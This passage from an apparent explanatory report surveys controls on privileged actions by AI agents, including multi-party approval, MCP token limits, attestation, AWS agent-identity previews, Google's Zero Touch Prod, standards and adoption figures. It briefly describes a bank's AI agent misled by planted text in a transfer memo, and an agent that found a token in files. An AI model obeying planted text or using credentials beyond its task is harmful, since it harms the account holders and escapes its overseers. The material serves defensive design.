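| AWS multi-party approval | Several approvers' logins and email | Yes, one waiting operation | Seven operations on backup vaults and payment keys | The approval team |
| Snowflake Multi-party Approval | A second person's account | Yes, the change under review | Critical account operations | Two people, if the policy protects its own settings |
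| Google Privileged Access Manager | The approvers' accounts, which may belong to programs | No, a role for a set time | Everything the role allows | Its administrators and anyone who can edit the access policy |
| Microsoft PIM | One approver's account | No, a role for a set time | Everything the role allows | A Privileged Role Administrator, for Entra roles |
| Google Binary Authorization | Signatures from a build system or person | The image, but not its settings | Container deployments | The policy's administrators and anyone allowed to use the override |
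| GitHub environments | The pipeline and one reviewer's account | The commit, but not what the job downloads | Jobs that use the environment | Repository administrators, unless the owners forbid it |
| Trusted publishing at npm and PyPI | The pipeline | No approval | Package releases | The package's owners |
| AWS KMS attestation conditions | The machine | No approval | Five operations with keys | Anyone who can edit the key's policy |
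| Coding agents' permission prompts | Nobody beyond the user of the session | Often only the command's text | Commands the agent proposes | The user |

None of these products alone verifies the machine, the pipeline and the person for one exact change, but the rental company could combine several of them for a deployment. A GitHub reviewer could approve the commit, the pipeline could build and sign the image, and Binary Authorization could admit only that image.

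AWS's multi-party approval doesn't cover deleting an ordinary volume, and a temporary role that allowed it would permit other deletions too. The company would therefore still need its own gateway to verify the approver's signature.

### What coding agents and MCP check

Coding agents still rely mainly on the permission prompts and standing approvals described earlier. When an agent reaches a cloud service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the server can at least require a token, and the protocol specifies how to use OAuth for connections over the web.

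That token doesn't determine which actions the agent may take. Silverlock notes that MCP's authorisation layer has no policy for individual tools or their arguments. A server that accepts a token for managing storage must still decide whether the caller may use the deletion tool on the production volume. DPoP, a standard that protects against stolen tokens by tying each one to a key held by the client, doesn't authorise individual tool calls either. The client signs the request's web address and type but not its body, where MCP puts the tool's name and arguments.

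AWS's method of signing requests includes a hash of the body, so the signature no longer matches if somebody replaces the volume's identifier on the way to AWS. The signature shows that a program with a certain role sent exactly this request. Zuplo's *AWS IAM (SigV4) authentication for MCP servers* explains that this method is outside the MCP specification of 28 July 2026 and that MCP clients don't support it directly, though AWS supplies a local program that adds the signature.

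*Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a talk for the Confidential Computing Summit, reports that the proposals for that specification did not include hardware attestation a few weeks before its release. The talk promotes hardware attestation, so it may be biased towards finding such gaps. It also describes an open-source research prototype of an MCP server with a mode that works only with attestation, and a system at Uber that gives each agent a SPIFFE identity and records which engineer it acts for. Uber's identities do not include hardware evidence.

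The same talk overstates what attestation would add. In one example attack, text in the memo field of a €0.01 bank transfer misled a bank's AI agent. The main slides say that attesting the whole path would make this attack impossible, but an appendix acknowledges that a genuine, attested agent can still fall for planted text and that fixed rules must limit what it does.

### Previews for agents' identities

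AWS announced several products for controlling agents at its Las Vegas conference in early December 2026. One of them, AWS IAM for Agents, gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*. An existing AWS product, AgentCore, already let customers give agents identities and keep their tokens for outside services in a vault.

Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes an AWS preview feature that gives separate identities to agents sharing the same AWS role. If three agents at the rental company use one role, a rule could let only the migration agent change the database, and the log would show which of the three acted. The preview covers only AWS's Kubernetes service and AgentCore. AWS assigns the identities using what it calls attestation information from the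 service that runs each agent. As in SPIRE, this information does not have to include a hardware measurement.

Another preview, the IAM Credential Broker, obtains short-lived tokens for outside services such as Snowflake and Azure. The long-lived credentials stay inside the broker instead of in files, where the PocketOS agent found its token. An agent acting for a user gets only that user's access. The user approves once, and the broker then renews the tokens in the background, according to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*. But the approval covers access to a service for the whole task, and doesn't distinguish reading a table from deleting it.

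AWS Greenlight, also in public preview, could help with that distinction. Customers define rules for what agents may do, and Greenlight uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to check whether an agent follows them. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* reports that Greenlight can also infer rules from a company's data. A company should have a person review any inferred rule about deletions, because automated reasoning can't show that the rule itself is right.

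Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, sees a harder problem in governing agents beyond AWS. Large companies run agents across several clouds and business applications, and van der Hout says in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that the industry has not fully solved how to govern them together. Van der Hout also advises customers whose provider runs both the infrastructure and the agents to test that provider's controls independently. The new products give these customers more detailed evidence, but AWS would still produce all of it.

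### Google's controls before agents

Google built comparable controls for its own engineers long before companies had AI agents to restrict. Most of its services run on Borg, an internal system that decides which machines run which programs. Binary Authorization for Borg checks programs when someone deploys them. A service's policy can require that a second person reviewed the code and that Google's build system produced the program from that code. This is meant to stop employees from using their own programs to reach customers' data.

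Code review doesn't help if engineers can log in to production and type commands. Google therefore also developed Zero Touch Prod, which allows a production change only if automation makes it, software has checked it beforehand, or an engineer uses an audited emergency route. Engineers send risky commands to a proxy, a program that checks and logs each command and can require a second person's approval before running it. The proxy is very similar to the gateway that an agent would use.

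*Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book by Google engineers, estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages Google evaluated. The estimate comes from the company that built the system, but it is relevant to agents that make mistakes faster than people do, because it concerns similar mistakes by skilled staff. It also suggests that the benefit would be modest, since most of the outages had causes that such a gate would not have addressed.

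### What AI companies disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described requiring approval from a second person for access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic included this control among the security measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to storage containing weights requires approval from several people and expires after a set period.

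These measures protect the companies' most valuable files from theft, but they do not show whether an agent at either company needs a second person's approval to change a production system. In 2024 OpenAI also called for future graphics processors that can attest to their state before they receive a model's weights. This was a proposal and did not describe hardware the company was using.

### Standards under development

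Products from different companies can't easily exchange evidence about agents without common standards, most of which are still at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has a project on agent identity. In April, the project had published a concept paper with five areas of work but no guidance on implementing them (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*). In November, Bhatia and Neuman still described it as a proposed demonstration of how existing standards could identify agents, handle delegation and record their actions.

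The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, set up a working group for agents in late April 2026. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* lists the group's three subjects as verifiable instructions from users, authentication of agents, and delegation for purchases. Verifiable instructions are the most relevant to privileged actions, because a signed instruction could show what a person asked an agent to do. The group is still developing its standards, so companies can't rely on them yet.

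Payments are further ahead than production changes. In early 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, an open standard that ties an agent's purchases to a person's authorisation. Bhatia and Neuman accept that its cryptography is sound for fixed limits such as the amount, the merchant and the time allowed, but they object to the name because no signature can show that a purchase matches what the person wanted. A similar standard for cloud changes could prove that a deletion stayed within signed limits, but auditors should not treat that as proof that the person wanted the deletion.

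At the Internet Engineering Task Force, the RATS architecture for attestation is published, but the agent identity draft by Kasselman and colleagues is still in progress. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April that the draft's security sections were unfinished. They judged SPIFFE ready for production, but found delegation through several agents to be among the weakest areas.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone cannot close the gaps in agents' identity, because a credential cannot guarantee what an unpredictable agent will do next. This limitation matters less for a gateway that checks each deletion separately.

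### How widely companies use these controls

Many companies do not yet appear to have taken even the basic steps. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

The number of identities to manage is also growing. ITPro cites a survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in identities that belong to software rather than people. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million such identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. Both figures cover ordinary programs as well as agents, and neither measures how well companies control these identities.

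*Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* puts companies' adoption of confidential computing, the use of hardware TEEs to protect data and code, at 75%, citing the research firm IDC. The figure does not separate trials from production use or show what the hardware protects. A company that uses a TEE to analyse medical records may still run its deployment gateway on an ordinary server.

None of these surveys measures the share of production changes that needed a verified person's approval or passed through an attested authority. AWS's announcements of multi-party approval give no customer numbers either. It would be useful to survey companies on which privileged actions their agents can take and, for each one, whether a person or program could still carry it out alone.
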